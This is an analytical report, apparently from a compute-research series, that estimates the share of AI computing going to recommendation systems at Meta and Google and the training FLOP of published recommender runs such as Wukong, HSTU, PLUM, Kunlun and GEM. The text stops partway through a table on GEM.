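Facebook trained its recommendation models for News Feed and search more often than the other workloads that Acun and colleagues compared, which included translation and face detection. Some recommenders also used streaming training, according to Hazelwood and colleagues. Engineers increased the work further by trying out variants. They could choose from thousands of input features and change the size of the networks and tables, and Acun and colleagues found a wide variety of models when they analysed more than 500 training runs.

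The growth figures from Naumov and colleagues also suggest that the increase in training compute came mainly from running more jobs. If the number of training jobs rose sevenfold while the computing they used rose fourfold, the average job used about 40% less computing. The two multiples are approximate and may not cover exactly the same jobs.

Google's recommenders changed quickly too. In their 2023 paper, Jouppi and colleagues followed one production model, DLRM0, from 2017 to 2022. Google released 43 versions of it, about one every six weeks. Over those five years, its network grew 4.2 times and its embeddings grew 3.8 times. By 2022 it had only 137 million weights outside the embeddings, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameter count.

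### How far the claim holds

The 79% figure describes Facebook's servers and was meant to get hardware researchers' attention. The post on Computer Architecture Today pointed out that none of the machine-learning papers counted at four leading conferences over five years had tailored a design to recommenders. The size of Facebook's recommendation workload was a good argument for changing that, and later papers on recommender hardware often open with it. They tend to leave out the company's name, so the figure reads as a fact about data centres in general. The name is already missing from the introduction of Gupta and colleagues' paper, which applies the 79% to "a production-scale data center", although the caption a few lines later does name Facebook.

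The claim holds for Facebook in about 2019 and 2020, when recommendation took more than 70% of inference cycles and more than half of training cycles. Its combined share was therefore also above half, whatever the balance between training and inference, as long as Facebook counted cycles the same way for both. The evidence is Facebook's own, and no outsider has been able to check it, but it is consistent across several papers written for different purposes. Hazelwood and colleagues' description suggests that recommendation already took most inference cycles by the start of 2018. These are shares of processor time, and recommendation's share of the arithmetic may have been considerably lower.

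Recommendation may have taken most of Google's inference computing on TPUs in 2016, if most of the multilayer perceptrons were ranking models. From 2019 to 2022 it probably did not take most of the computing on TPUs, where its share was about a quarter. Google's use of CPUs for recommendation in those years is unknown.

There is no good basis for extending the claim to large data centres as a group. Companies that earned most of their money from feeds, short videos or online shopping had the same reasons as Facebook to run small models constantly, so a high share at Alibaba or ByteDance around 2020 would be unsurprising. A company that mostly rented out its servers would have had a different mix of work, depending on what its customers ran.

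## How much of the large companies' AI computing goes to recommendation now?

Meta has disclosed more than any other company about how it divides its AI computing. Recommendation probably still took around half of its running GPU capacity at the end of 2025, though the evidence is consistent with anything from a fifth to two-thirds. The share has probably fallen since then, because language models have received most of the new capacity. The share is lower at Google, and nobody has published enough to calculate a worldwide figure.

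### Meta's fleet in 2024

The figure of one half comes from Balaji of Meta, who put recommendation models' share of the company's GPU infrastructure at 50% in a November 2024 talk, *Architectural Challenges in Modern AI Workloads*, at a workshop of the SC24 supercomputing conference. In another talk there, Balaji described a fleet of 350,000 Nvidia H100s, or 600,000 "H100 equivalents" with Meta's other GPUs included. Half of that would be 300,000 H100 equivalents for recommendation. The 50% figure is known only second-hand, and it could refer to the number of chips, their computing power or their running time.

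Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had described a similar division that April in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg* (2024). Meta had built two clusters of roughly 24,000 GPUs each to train its largest language models, together about 14% of the 350,000 H100s it expected to own by the end of the year. Zuckerberg said that a lot of Meta's GPUs trained models for Reels, its short-video service, and for the Facebook and Instagram feeds. Inference also used a large share because the apps have so many users.

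Language models quickly took up a larger share of AI computing. By late 2024 Meta had a cluster of about 100,000 H100s for them, roughly 15% of the company's AI computing at the time, as Epoch AI estimates in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). In a history of its infrastructure, Meta (2025) describes emptying five working data centres to build a single cluster of 129,000 H100s within months.

### The GPUs ordered for Reels

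Meta had many GPUs when the language-model boom began because it had fallen behind in short videos. Facebook and Instagram used to rank mainly thousands of posts from people and pages that a user followed. Zuckerberg told Patel that recommending videos from strangers raised the number of candidates to hundreds of millions, and that Meta lacked the hardware to catch up with TikTok as fast as he wanted. He decided to order enough GPUs for Reels and the feeds, then double the order in case another need arose. He thought that need would involve training large models, probably for content, but it turned out to be language models.

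By this account, Meta used the spare half of the order for language models and took no hardware from Reels. But the company's history suggests that some hardware did move from recommendation to language models. Its first large AI clusters had 4,000 GPUs and trained ranking and recommendation models, typically in jobs of 128 GPUs. When language models took off in 2022, engineers had to scale training jobs to 2,000 and then 4,000 GPUs within a few weeks. That is too little time to build new clusters, so the language models almost certainly ran on the ones built for recommendation.

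Besides reassigning the chips, the engineers had to make interruptions less frequent, because a single failed GPU stops the whole cluster in a 4,000-GPU job but only a small piece of work in a 128-GPU job. Meta and its partners eventually reduced the rate of interruptions about fiftyfold.

Capacity can also move back to recommendation. On Meta's earnings call in October 2025, Zuckerberg told investors that if superintelligence took longer than hoped, the company would use the extra computing to improve its core business. GPUs make this fairly easy because they can run both recommendation and language models. Meta adds five or six types of hardware a year, though, and says the mix makes it difficult to move work between machines and leaves some underused. Even so, the original purpose of a GPU order is weak evidence of how the chips are used a few years later.

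### What Meta tells investors

Meta's statements to investors are mostly about money. In its results for the first quarter of 2025, Meta forecast capital spending of $64–72 billion for the year and said most of it would go to its "core business". The core business includes recommendation and advertising models, but also the ordinary servers and buildings behind the apps. It could therefore receive most of Meta's capital spending but less than half of its AI spending.

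In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, 70% of Meta's capital spending was for AI and 51% went to the core business. The 30% that was not for AI would all belong to the core business, leaving 21% for recommenders and other core AI, or 30% of the AI spending (21 ÷ 70). If only 60% of capital spending was for AI, the same calculation gives 18%. Both examples use the smallest possible majority for the core business, which may have received far more than 51%.

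By October 2025 the balance was shifting toward language models. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said capital spending would grow in 2026 to support AI in the core business, non-AI needs and Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds the company's language models. The lab's needs were growing the most. Zuckerberg described the apps and the advertising business as "compute-starved" because Meta was putting so many resources into future projects.

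In July 2026, an analyst asked about the different uses of Meta's computing. Zuckerberg gave no percentages but said "a substantial amount" went towards training models to be a leading lab, according to the transcript of Meta's call (2026). He said the rest was for the core business, new consumer products, business agents, paid access to Meta's models and possibly direct sales of computing capacity.

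Meta's capital spending is growing fast. The company forecast $70–72 billion for 2025 and $130–145 billion for 2026. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly twice as much as a year earlier, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Computing capacity may not have grown at the same rate. Meta raised its spending forecast in the first quarter mainly because components had become more expensive (Meta, 2026).

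### Meta's own chips

Meta runs some of its recommendation work on chips it designs itself, called MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator). Competition for GPUs was one reason to build them. *Next Gen MTIA* (Maddury, Kansal and Wu, 2024), the slides for a conference talk on a chip for recommendation inference, lists "capacity constraints due to GenAI demand" among the problems with using GPUs.

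This chip, now called MTIA 200, entered Meta's data centres in the first half of 2024. It can perform 354 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H100, but it draws only 90 watts. By September 2025, Meta was using MTIA at scale, mainly for advertising.

Meta has since added a training chip, the MTIA 300, designed around the heavy communication that large embedding tables require. On a GPU, communication and arithmetic compete for the same processing units (Krishnamurthy and Bland, *MTIA 300*, 2026). The MTIA 300 has 16 separate communication engines, and its large matrix multiplications run less than 0.5% slower when the chip is communicating at the same time.

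Meta does not say how many MTIA chips it runs. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining MTIA* that the share of advertising decisions made on them is also unknown. Even a chip count would soon no longer show how much computing goes to recommendation, because Meta designed the next models, the MTIA 400, 450 and 500, mostly or partly for generative AI.

### An estimate for the end of 2025

Epoch AI has the most detailed public estimate of how AI developers' computing is divided. It converts each chip to H100 equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. For Meta, it estimates how many Nvidia and AMD chips the company owned, subtracts those not yet installed, and estimates what share of the rest went to Meta Superintelligence Labs.

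The method counts everything outside the lab as "core business", which includes any other AI work in Meta's apps, so it does not measure recommendation separately. The split between the lab and core business is also the weakest part of the estimate, and Epoch AI calls it "vibe-sy". It is based on Meta's general statements about its priorities, an offhand remark by analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommenders had 50–60% of Meta's GPUs, and a model by the research firm SemiAnalysis that assigns about half of the capacity added in 2025 to the lab.

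The table gives an estimate for the core business based on Epoch AI's figures. In the first four rows, the low and high values are the ends of 90% ranges. The last row is the running fleet multiplied by the core-business share.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips owned (H100 equivalents) | 1.87 million | 2.31 million | 2.84 million |
| Share installed and running | 62% | 74% | 91% |
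| Running fleet (H100 equivalents) | 1.31 million | 1.72 million | 2.29 million |
| Share outside Meta Superintelligence Labs | 19% | 48% | 67% |
| Core business (H100 equivalents) | 0.25 million | 0.83 million | 1.53 million |

The extremes in the last row are unlikely, because each requires the fleet and the share to be at the same end of their ranges. The central figure is more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok (about 0.6 million H100 equivalents), and about 70% of the estimate for Anthropic.

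Several assumptions affect the result:

- **All core-business AI is recommendation.** This makes the estimate too high. If a tenth of the work were something else, such as translation, the central share would fall from 48% to 43%.
- **MTIA chips are left out.** This makes it too low, but probably not by much for 2025, when Epoch AI considers their numbers relatively small. An MTIA 200 is worth 0.18 H100 equivalents, so it would take about 1.5 million of them to raise the share from 48% to 55%.
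- **CPUs are left out.** Any recommendation work still running on ordinary servers would add to the total.
- **Rented computing is left out.** Epoch AI thinks Meta may have rented about 91,000 H100 equivalents and assigns them all to the language-model lab. Including them lowers the core business's share to 46%.

The estimate also refers to computing capacity. Recommenders' share of the arithmetic actually performed was probably lower, because their model FLOPs utilization (MFU) tends to be lower than that of language models.

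It is unclear whether recommendation still had most of Meta's AI capacity at the end of 2025. The drop in its share since 2020 is also hard to measure, because the earlier figures are shares of processor cycles and the newer ones are shares of peak GPU capacity.

### A smaller share of a much larger fleet

The share of Meta's computing that goes to recommendation can fall while the amount grows. Epoch AI estimates that the company had about 562,000 H100 equivalents running at the end of 2024, with 55% of them outside its language-model work. That is about 310,000, close to the 300,000 implied by Balaji's talks. A year later, the central estimate for computing outside language-model work was 830,000, about 2.7 times as much, although its share had fallen to 48%.

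Both shares are rough guesses, but the conclusion that the core business's capacity grew is more certain than either. The running fleet tripled in 2025. If the core business started the year with 310,000 H100 equivalents, its capacity would have shrunk only if its share had fallen below 18% by the end of the year, which is just outside Epoch AI's range. Li's statement that spending on core AI would grow again in 2026 also supports this conclusion.

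The share has probably fallen further since then because of Prometheus, Meta's cluster in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) reports that Meta used the cluster's first phase to train Muse, its new family of language, image and video models. Two years earlier, the site was an ordinary data centre handling web traffic. It now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and Meta plans to expand it to about a million.

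The main chips there include Nvidia's GB200, which has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s. A million chips at least that fast would have more computing power than Meta's entire GPU fleet had at the end of 2025. If Meta added 2.5 million H100 equivalents for language models and doubled the core business's capacity from 0.83 to 1.66 million, the core business's share would still fall from 48% to 33%.

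Better efficiency could reduce the number of chips recommendation needs, but Meta seems to be using its efficiency gains to run larger models. Rijo reports that Meta nearly tripled the computing efficiency of Andromeda, the system that selects candidate advertisements, by changing its models and letting it run on Nvidia, AMD and MTIA chips. Li said in October 2025 that the company expected to significantly increase the data and computing used to train its recommenders in 2026, and in July 2026 that it was still making the models more complex and training them on longer user histories.

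Recommendation and language-model computing are also starting to overlap. A language model now identifies features such as topic and tone in every public Reels and feed post on Instagram, and ranking systems can use the results. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta introduced a system that uses language models to select advertisements directly. This work could be counted as language-model computing, based on the type of model, or as recommendation, based on its purpose. As it grows, a single figure for recommendation's share will mean less.

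### Google and the Chinese companies

Epoch AI cites statements by Google's finance chief that Google Cloud took about half of the company's machine-learning computing in 2025 and would take just over half in 2026. Cloud serves outside customers and businesses that use Google's Gemini models. The other half covered all of Google's internal AI work, including Gemini for consumers, research at Google DeepMind, advertising, YouTube and search. Recommendation for Google's own products must therefore have taken well under half of the total, although Google did not say whether it was measuring chips, electricity or money.

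A narrower estimate requires guesswork. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's models and research took 57% of the internal half, with a range of 40–81%. That leaves about 21% of Google's AI computing for its other internal uses, or 10–30% across the range. With 3.42 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025, the central estimate is about 0.74 million. This covers translation, maps, self-driving cars and many other products as well as recommenders. SemiAnalysis attributes about 40% of all Google's computing to DeepMind's training alone, which would leave only 10% for consumer Gemini, recommendation and the rest of Google's internal work.

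Google may therefore use about as much computing for recommendation as Meta, or much less, but recommendation takes up a smaller share of Google's larger fleet. A share below a quarter would be consistent with Google's TPU figures from 2019 to 2022, although those figures don't measure the same thing.

ByteDance, Kuaishou and Alibaba do not appear to have published a comparable split, and Epoch AI's data on chip users covers only five American developers so far. ByteDance and Kuaishou earn much of their money from short videos, so recommendation could easily take a large part of their computing. But both also develop generative models, and we cannot tell how they divide their chips without figures.

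### Why there is no worldwide figure

The available figures leave a very wide range for the share of AI computing that goes to recommendation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had about 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Meta's core business accounted for 0.83 million of these, or about 5%. The five developers with the most computing, including Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, together probably used less than half of the total.

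Recommendation's share is therefore between a few per cent and a little over half. The upper end would require almost all computing outside those five developers to be recommendation, which it certainly wasn't. Epoch AI expects the remainder to include smaller language-model companies, openly available language models, and models for images, sound, biology and robotics, as well as recommenders, but does not estimate how much each uses.

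Data on who owns AI chips doesn't show how much of their computing goes to recommendation. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. But much of this is rented out, and Amazon's chip count doesn't show which customers, such as online shops, use its servers to run recommenders. Ownership is also only partly known, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of computing to unnamed "other" customers. A worldwide estimate would require data on what the cloud companies' customers run, how the Chinese platforms divide their chips between recommendation and other work, and how much recommendation still runs on CPUs and custom chips.

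## How much compute have published recommender training runs used?

Excluding Meta's advertising model GEM, the largest single recommender training run that can be estimated from published numbers used about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a little under half of GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23. Google ran it in 2025 as an experiment on YouTube data. Meta's Wukong and Kunlun recommenders took about 5% and 10% of GPT-3's training compute, respectively. But production recommenders keep training, and some probably use more compute in a year than GPT-3's training did.

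Five papers give enough detail to calculate training compute. Mudigere and colleagues described Meta's DLRMs in 2021. Two other Meta teams published much larger models in 2024. Zhang, Luo and colleagues enlarged the neural network of a conventional recommender (*Wukong*), and Zhai and colleagues built generative recommenders from a new kind of layer called HSTU. He, Heldt and colleagues turned Google's Gemini language models into recommenders for YouTube (*PLUM*, 2025). Hou and colleagues described Kunlun, a recommender for Meta's advertisements, in February 2026.

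| Model | Parameters | Training FLOP per sample | Samples | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-3's | Source of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-trillion-parameter DLRM (Meta, 2021) | 12 trillion, nearly all embedding | 15 million | 100 billion (assumed) | 1.5 × 10^18 | 0.0005% | derived |
| DLRM-A (Meta, 2021) | 793 billion embedding, 0.3 billion dense | 1.9 billion | 100 billion (assumed) | 1.9 × 10^20 | 0.06% | derived |
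| Wukong, largest version (Meta, 2024) | 627 billion embedding, 17 billion dense | 108 billion | 146 billion | 1.6 × 10^22 | 5% | derived |
| HSTU, largest version (Meta, 2024) | up to 1.5 trillion, about 0.13 billion dense | about 16 trillion | a year of data | about 3 × 10^23 per year | about 100% | stated as "close to" GPT-3 |
| PLUM, continued pre-training (Google, 2025) | 4.2 billion, 0.9 billion active | – | 260 billion tokens | 1 × 10^22 | 3% | stated |
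| PLUM, largest fine-tuning run (Google, 2025) | over 10 billion, 3 billion active | 28 trillion | 5 billion | 1.4 × 10^23 | 44% | derived |
| Kunlun (Meta, 2026) | – | 465 billion | 70 billion | 3.3 × 10^22 | 10% | derived |

The FLOP per sample include the backward pass. They are hard to compare between rows because what counts as a sample differs by model. For a DLRM, Wukong or Kunlun, a sample is one person paired with one item. For HSTU, it is a person's whole history, with a prediction for each item in it, so Zhai and colleagues typically need 10 to 100 times fewer samples to train it than to train a DLRM. For PLUM, it is a history of roughly 100 watched videos followed by the next video the person watched.

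The table covers only Meta and Google. Kuaishou, ByteDance, Meituan and LinkedIn also train large recommenders, and some of their runs may be larger than the ones in the table.

### Meta's DLRMs

Mudigere and colleagues measured how fast their cluster trained, which gives a total only in combination with a number of samples. A reasonable guess is 100 billion, because Zhai and colleagues later trained models at Meta on the equivalent of 100 billion DLRM examples. At 1.2 million samples per second, DLRM-A would get through that many in 23 hours:

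3 × 638 million FLOP × 100 billion samples ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about 1/1,600 of GPT-3's training compute. The 12-trillion-parameter model would take 16 hours to train and use less than a hundredth of DLRM-A's compute.

Mudigere and colleagues designed their system to shorten training, and they report that it cut total training time for production models by a factor of 40. At a fortieth of the speed, DLRM-A would have needed more than five weeks to train on the same samples.

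If the cluster had trained DLRM-A continuously for a year, it would have used 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 23% of GPT-3's compute. That is an upper limit for 128 chips, and the real total was probably far lower. Zhai and colleagues plot the yearly compute of these DLRMs next to that of their own models, which they describe as three orders of magnitude more complex. If their models used about as much compute as GPT-3, the DLRMs used about 3 × 10^20 FLOP per year. DLRM-A would reach that total after about 160 billion samples, so the guess of 100 billion seems to be the right order of magnitude.

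### Wukong

Companies had mostly enlarged their recommenders by adding rows to the embedding tables. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a recommender would also keep improving as its network grew. They fixed the embedding tables at 627 billion parameters and trained networks of different sizes on the same 146 billion samples from Meta.

Wukong's network is a stack of layers that take dot products between pairs of embeddings. Each layer outputs a new set of embeddings, which the next layer combines. One layer can therefore capture combinations of two features, two layers can capture combinations of four, and three layers can capture combinations of eight.

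The largest version of Wukong used 108 GFLOP per example. Zhang and colleagues define this figure as the model's complexity "during model training" and don't say whether it includes the backward pass, but it almost certainly does. A forward pass takes 2 FLOP per weight, while forward and backward passes together take 6. Widening the top network of an ordinary DLRM raised its parameters from 632.39 to 638.62 billion and its compute from 31 to 71.23 GFLOP per example, or about 6.5 FLOP per added weight. The step up to the largest Wukong added 6.7 FLOP per added weight.

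The total is then:

108 billion FLOP × 146 billion samples ≈ 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP

Treating the 108 GFLOP as a forward pass alone and multiplying by three gives 4.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is probably three times too high.

The results gave Meta a reason to use more compute. Wukong's prediction error fell by roughly 0.1% each time its compute per example quadrupled, and Zhang and colleagues treat a 0.02% improvement on this dataset as significant. The larger versions were still improving when they reached the end of the training data.

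### What "GPT-3/LLaMa-2 scale" means

Zhai and colleagues report in their abstract that their recommenders improve predictably with training compute "up to GPT-3/LLaMa-2 scale". In their conference slides, they specify the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These comparisons do not establish that Meta trained a recommender in a single run as large as GPT-3's.

The body of the paper makes a narrower claim. Zhai and colleagues write that the compute of the largest models they could test was close to that of the two language models when "normalized over 365 days". They count by the year because they use streaming training, so the result is best read as a rate. It is probably also a projection, since nothing in the paper suggests that they trained the largest model for a full year.

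They give no total in FLOP, either in the main text or in the appendices, but their scaling charts provide a check. The horizontal axis shows training compute per day in petaFLOP (10^15 FLOP). To match GPT-3 over a year, a recommender would have to use:

3.14 × 10^23 FLOP ÷ 365 days ≈ 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP per day, or 860,000 petaFLOP per day

The axis for ranking models ends at 1,000,000, so a model of this size would fit just inside the right-hand edge. The axes for retrieval models end at 100,000, or only 3.65 × 10^22 FLOP per year, so the comparison with GPT-3 must refer to a ranking model. The charts are consistent with the claim, although the end of an axis is not a measurement.

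The design of the largest model allows a second check. It had 24 layers, embeddings of 1,024 numbers and histories of up to 8,192 tokens. If its attention was as wide as its embeddings, as in a smaller version that Zhai and colleagues describe, each layer had about 5.2 million weights and the whole stack about 126 million. The forward pass for a full history would then need:

- 252 million FLOP per token for the weights
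- about 400 million FLOP per token for attention, on average
- 8,192 × 652 million ≈ 5.3 trillion FLOP for the whole history

Training takes three times as much, or about 16 trillion FLOP per history. At that rate, training on 54 million full histories per day would match GPT-3's training compute in a year. Zhai and colleagues deployed their models on a platform with billions of daily users, so they would have had little difficulty finding enough histories. The number of people whose histories were used could have been much higher, because most histories are shorter and the training method skips parts of the long ones.

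The hardware needed for a recommender to match GPT-3's training compute in a year is also plausible. Spread over a year, GPT-3's total averages 10 petaflop/s. On 256 H100s, the most that Zhai and colleagues report for a job in their smaller experiments, this is 39 teraflop/s per chip, or about 4% of the peak 16-bit rate. The two totals may be similar, but GPT-3 trained at 246 petaflop/s for about two weeks, which required about 25 times as much computing power at once.

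The phrase "close to" is also imprecise. Training Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2.7 times GPT-3's total, so a recommender's training compute cannot be very close to both. The difference looks small on the paper's chart of compute by year because each labelled step is a factor of 100.

It is not clear whether Meta ever deployed a model this large. The caption of that chart describes the generative recommenders on it as deployed models, but the text compares GPT-3 with the largest models tested. The scaling curve for ranking offers a rough way to estimate the deployed model's compute:

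prediction error = 0.549 − 0.0053 × ln(petaFLOP per day)

The error here is normalized entropy, for which lower is better. Zhai and colleagues report an error of 0.4845 for the ranking model they tested on users. On the curve, this corresponds to about 190,000 petaFLOP per day, or 7 × 10^22 FLOP per year, roughly a fifth of GPT-3's compute. The estimate is uncertain because an error only 0.005 lower would multiply it by 2.6, and the curve and the reported result may come from different test data. Still, it suggests that the model in use was several times smaller than the largest one tested.

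A year of streaming training resembles one finished run in that the recommender carries forward what it learned from all of that year's data, just as GPT-3 carries forward what it learned from 300 billion tokens. But much of a recommender's training only keeps it up to date as posts and tastes change. Language-model developers also have to update their models, usually by training new ones, and nobody adds the compute of all those runs to that of the first. The choice of a year is also arbitrary.

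The phrase is also a poor guide to how much data is available. According to the slides, recommendation systems generate 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens every day. At GPT-3's yearly compute, the largest HSTU model would process about 440 billion tokens per day. That is more than GPT-3 processed in its entire training, but less than half a per cent of the slides' lower figure, so compute limited these models much more than data did.

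### Kunlun

Kunlun is the Meta model whose training compute is easiest to estimate, because Hou and colleagues specify that their FLOP figure covers only the forward pass. The full model uses 154.9 GFLOP per sample, and the dataset has more than 70 billion samples from Meta's advertising business.

- forward pass: 154.9 billion FLOP per sample
- forward and backward passes: 3 × 154.9 billion ≈ 465 billion FLOP per sample
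- whole run: 465 billion × 70 billion ≈ 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP

Kunlun's training run used about 376 petaflop/s-days of compute, or 10.4% of GPT-3's. This is twice as much as the largest Wukong run used, because Kunlun did about four times as much arithmetic per sample on half as many samples.

The estimate assumes that the run used the whole dataset once. Hou and colleagues trained every model for one epoch (one pass through the training data), but they don't explicitly say that each run used all 70 billion samples. If the run used half of them, its compute would be half the estimate. It could also be somewhat higher, because "70B+" is a minimum.

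The run did not need a large cluster. Hou and colleagues used Nvidia B200 chips at 37% utilization. A B200 peaks at about 2,250 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so each chip would have delivered about 830. At that rate, the run would take about 450 chip-days, or three and a half days on 128 chips.

Kunlun and HSTU also differ in how much user behaviour they cover per FLOP of training. Kunlun trains on impressions, which are single occasions when a person saw an advertisement. If someone saw 50 advertisements, it processes 50 samples with largely the same history. HSTU processes the history once and learns from the person's response to every item in it. Zhai and colleagues calculate that this reduces the compute by a factor proportional to the length of the history. A FLOP of HSTU training can therefore cover much more user behaviour than a FLOP of Kunlun training, although Kunlun also uses hundreds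 or thousands of other inputs that HSTU leaves out.

### PLUM and the compute it inherited

PLUM starts from a language model, so its training compute has three parts. Google first trained a Gemini model on general data. PLUM then continued this pre-training with YouTube viewing histories and video descriptions, which taught the model new tokens that stand for videos. Finally, PLUM fine-tuned the model to predict which video a person would watch next.

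He and colleagues give no figure for the first part, the inherited compute. Pre-training a model with 900 million active parameters, the size YouTube uses, would take 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP per trillion tokens. Pre-training on several trillion tokens would have taken more compute than the continued pre-training.

For the second part, He and colleagues state 1 × 10^22 FLOP for each model size. This is hard to reconcile with the 260 billion tokens they report elsewhere in the paper, because the usual rule gives a much lower result:

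6 × 900 million active parameters × 260 billion tokens ≈ 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP

Attention may explain some of the difference, because the batch size and number of steps imply sequences of about 16,000 tokens, and attention accounts for a larger share of the arithmetic when sequences are long. But attention probably cannot explain a sevenfold difference, so the two figures may describe different training runs.

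Fine-tuning used the most compute. He and colleagues compared models of four sizes, each on 256 of Google's v6e TPUs. The largest, with 3 billion active parameters, saw about 5 billion examples of 1,536 tokens each:

6 × 3 billion × 1,536 × 5 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP

At 40% utilization, this would take 256 of these chips about 17 days, which is realistic for such a study. It is the largest single run in the table, but the resulting 3-billion-parameter model did not beat the 900-million one. He and colleagues suspect that it was trained on too few examples and with poor settings.

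He et al. tested how much the inherited training helped the 900M model by leaving out the Gemini pre-training, the continued pre-training, or both. They measured how often the video a person watched next was among the model's top ten predictions.

| Starting point for fine-tuning | Next video in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 19% |
| Gemini | 23% |
| Random weights, then continued pre-training | 27% |
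| Gemini, then continued pre-training | 28% |

Starting PLUM from Gemini raised the result by four points without continued pre-training, but by only one point with it. Counting the compute inherited from Gemini would increase PLUM's total, perhaps by a lot, but that compute contributed little to the quality of the final recommendations. For this kind of model, added compute is the better measure of how much compute Google used to make a recommender.

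### The experiments around each run

Each paper reports many runs, which together used far more compute than the largest run alone. Hou and colleagues trained the full Kunlun model and seven variants, each with one component removed or replaced. Some variants needed more compute per sample than the full model. The highest figure was about 222 GFLOP, which would bring that variant's total to 4.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 15% of GPT-3's. If all eight models trained on the full dataset, they used about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, almost 90% of GPT-3's total.

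Zhang and colleagues list 39 training runs on Meta's data, covering Wukong and six competing designs. Summed across the runs, compute per example is 995 billion FLOP. With 146 billion examples per run, the total is 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly ten times the compute of the largest Wukong run. The true total is probably a little lower, because training failed in two of the larger runs.

Three of PLUM's four fine-tuning runs used a total of at least 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The smallest model was trained for more than four passes over the data, and the 900M model was trained on more than twice as many examples as the largest one.

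The research behind a single recommender paper can therefore use about as much compute as GPT-3's final training run, even when each model uses a small fraction of that amount. This does not mean that recommender research used as much compute as language-model research, because GPT-3's total excludes the experiments that preceded the final run.

### A year of production training

By the yearly accounting of Zhai and colleagues, some production recommenders probably exceed GPT-3. YouTube's PLUM model has 900 million active parameters and trains on roughly 250 million new examples every day. If these are as long as the examples in the fine-tuning study, the daily compute is:

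6 × 900 million × 1,536 × 250 million ≈ 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP

The model would pass GPT-3's total training compute in about five months and use 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, 2.4 times as much as GPT-3. This requires an average of only 24 petaflop/s, which about 65 v6e TPUs could supply at 40% utilization.

The older YouTube model that PLUM competes with may use even more compute. It trains on several billion examples per day, and He and colleagues report that PLUM needs less than 55% as many FLOP. The older model would then use at least 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP per year, which is surprisingly high for a network with a hundredth of PLUM's dense parameters. Much of its compute may go to operations outside those parameters, such as comparing each prediction with a vocabulary of around ten million videos. Alternatively, PLUM's production examples may be shorter than those in the study, which would make both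 yearly figures too high.

Kunlun could match GPT-3's training compute without any change to the model if it trained on about 680 billion samples, or 1.9 billion per day for a year. YouTube's older model takes in more than that each day. Hou and colleagues report that Meta has deployed Kunlun in its major advertising models, but the deployed versions may be smaller than the one in the experiments or train on only part of the data.

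These yearly totals are small compared with those of recent language models. At 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP per year, PLUM would take about 13 years to reach the 10^25 FLOP that leading developers had passed by 2025.

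## How close does Meta's GEM come to a frontier language-model run?

GEM, the largest model behind Meta's advertising recommendations, probably uses about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in a month of training at full speed, or about 6 × 10^25 in a year. The largest known language-model run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A month of GEM training is about 1% of that total, and a year is about 13%. Meta has not published a total for GEM, so the GEM estimates depend on several assumptions and could be several times too high or too low.

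### A model that trains other models

Meta launched GEM, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, in 2025 to predict whether a person will click on an advertisement or "convert", which means buying the product or taking another action the advertiser wants. That November, Meta called it the industry's largest foundation model for recommendation, "trained at the scale of large language models". A foundation model is a large, general model that a company uses as the basis for many others.

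Some of GEM's inputs are sequences, such as the ads and posts a person has clicked on. The rest have no order, such as the person's age and location or the ad's format. The 2025 version processed the unordered inputs with an extended form of Wukong. GEM alternated between layers that processed the sequences and layers that combined them with the unordered inputs, so it did not have to compress the sequences into a short summary first.

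The current version of GEM uses the Kunlun design. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Meta's Generative Ads Model (GEM)* that this version has 2.5 times the complexity of earlier ones. It is a single model for all of Meta's advertising, whereas the company previously optimized separately for Facebook, Instagram and Reels.

GEM is too slow and expensive to score every candidate advertisement while a person waits, so Meta uses it to improve hundreds of smaller models that choose the advertisements. The best-known technique for this is knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large model's predictions. GEM's predictions can be out of date by the time a small model learns from them, so Meta adds a component that corrects them using the latest clicks and purchases. Some small models learn directly from GEM, and others from intermediate models that each specialise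 in one area.

The small models can also reuse some of GEM's parameters, or the lists of numbers it computes to represent people and advertisements. Li and colleagues describe a newer method, LoopFM, that passes on these representations along with a memory of past behaviour. They report that LoopFM doubles the benefit to the small models without adding to their compute or response time.

This arrangement lets Meta use far more arithmetic per sample in GEM than it could in a model that had to respond within a fraction of a second. It also makes GEM's compute harder to define, because GEM has to run forward passes to produce predictions for the small models, and the small models need their own training. The estimate below covers only GEM's own training.

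### Estimating GEM's training compute

In August 2026, Meta reported that GEM trained on "several thousand" latest-generation GPUs at 20–25% model FLOPs utilization (MFU). Estimating total training compute from these figures requires assumptions about the number of GPUs, their peak speed and the training time.

| Input or result | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 3,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | assumed, from "several thousand" |
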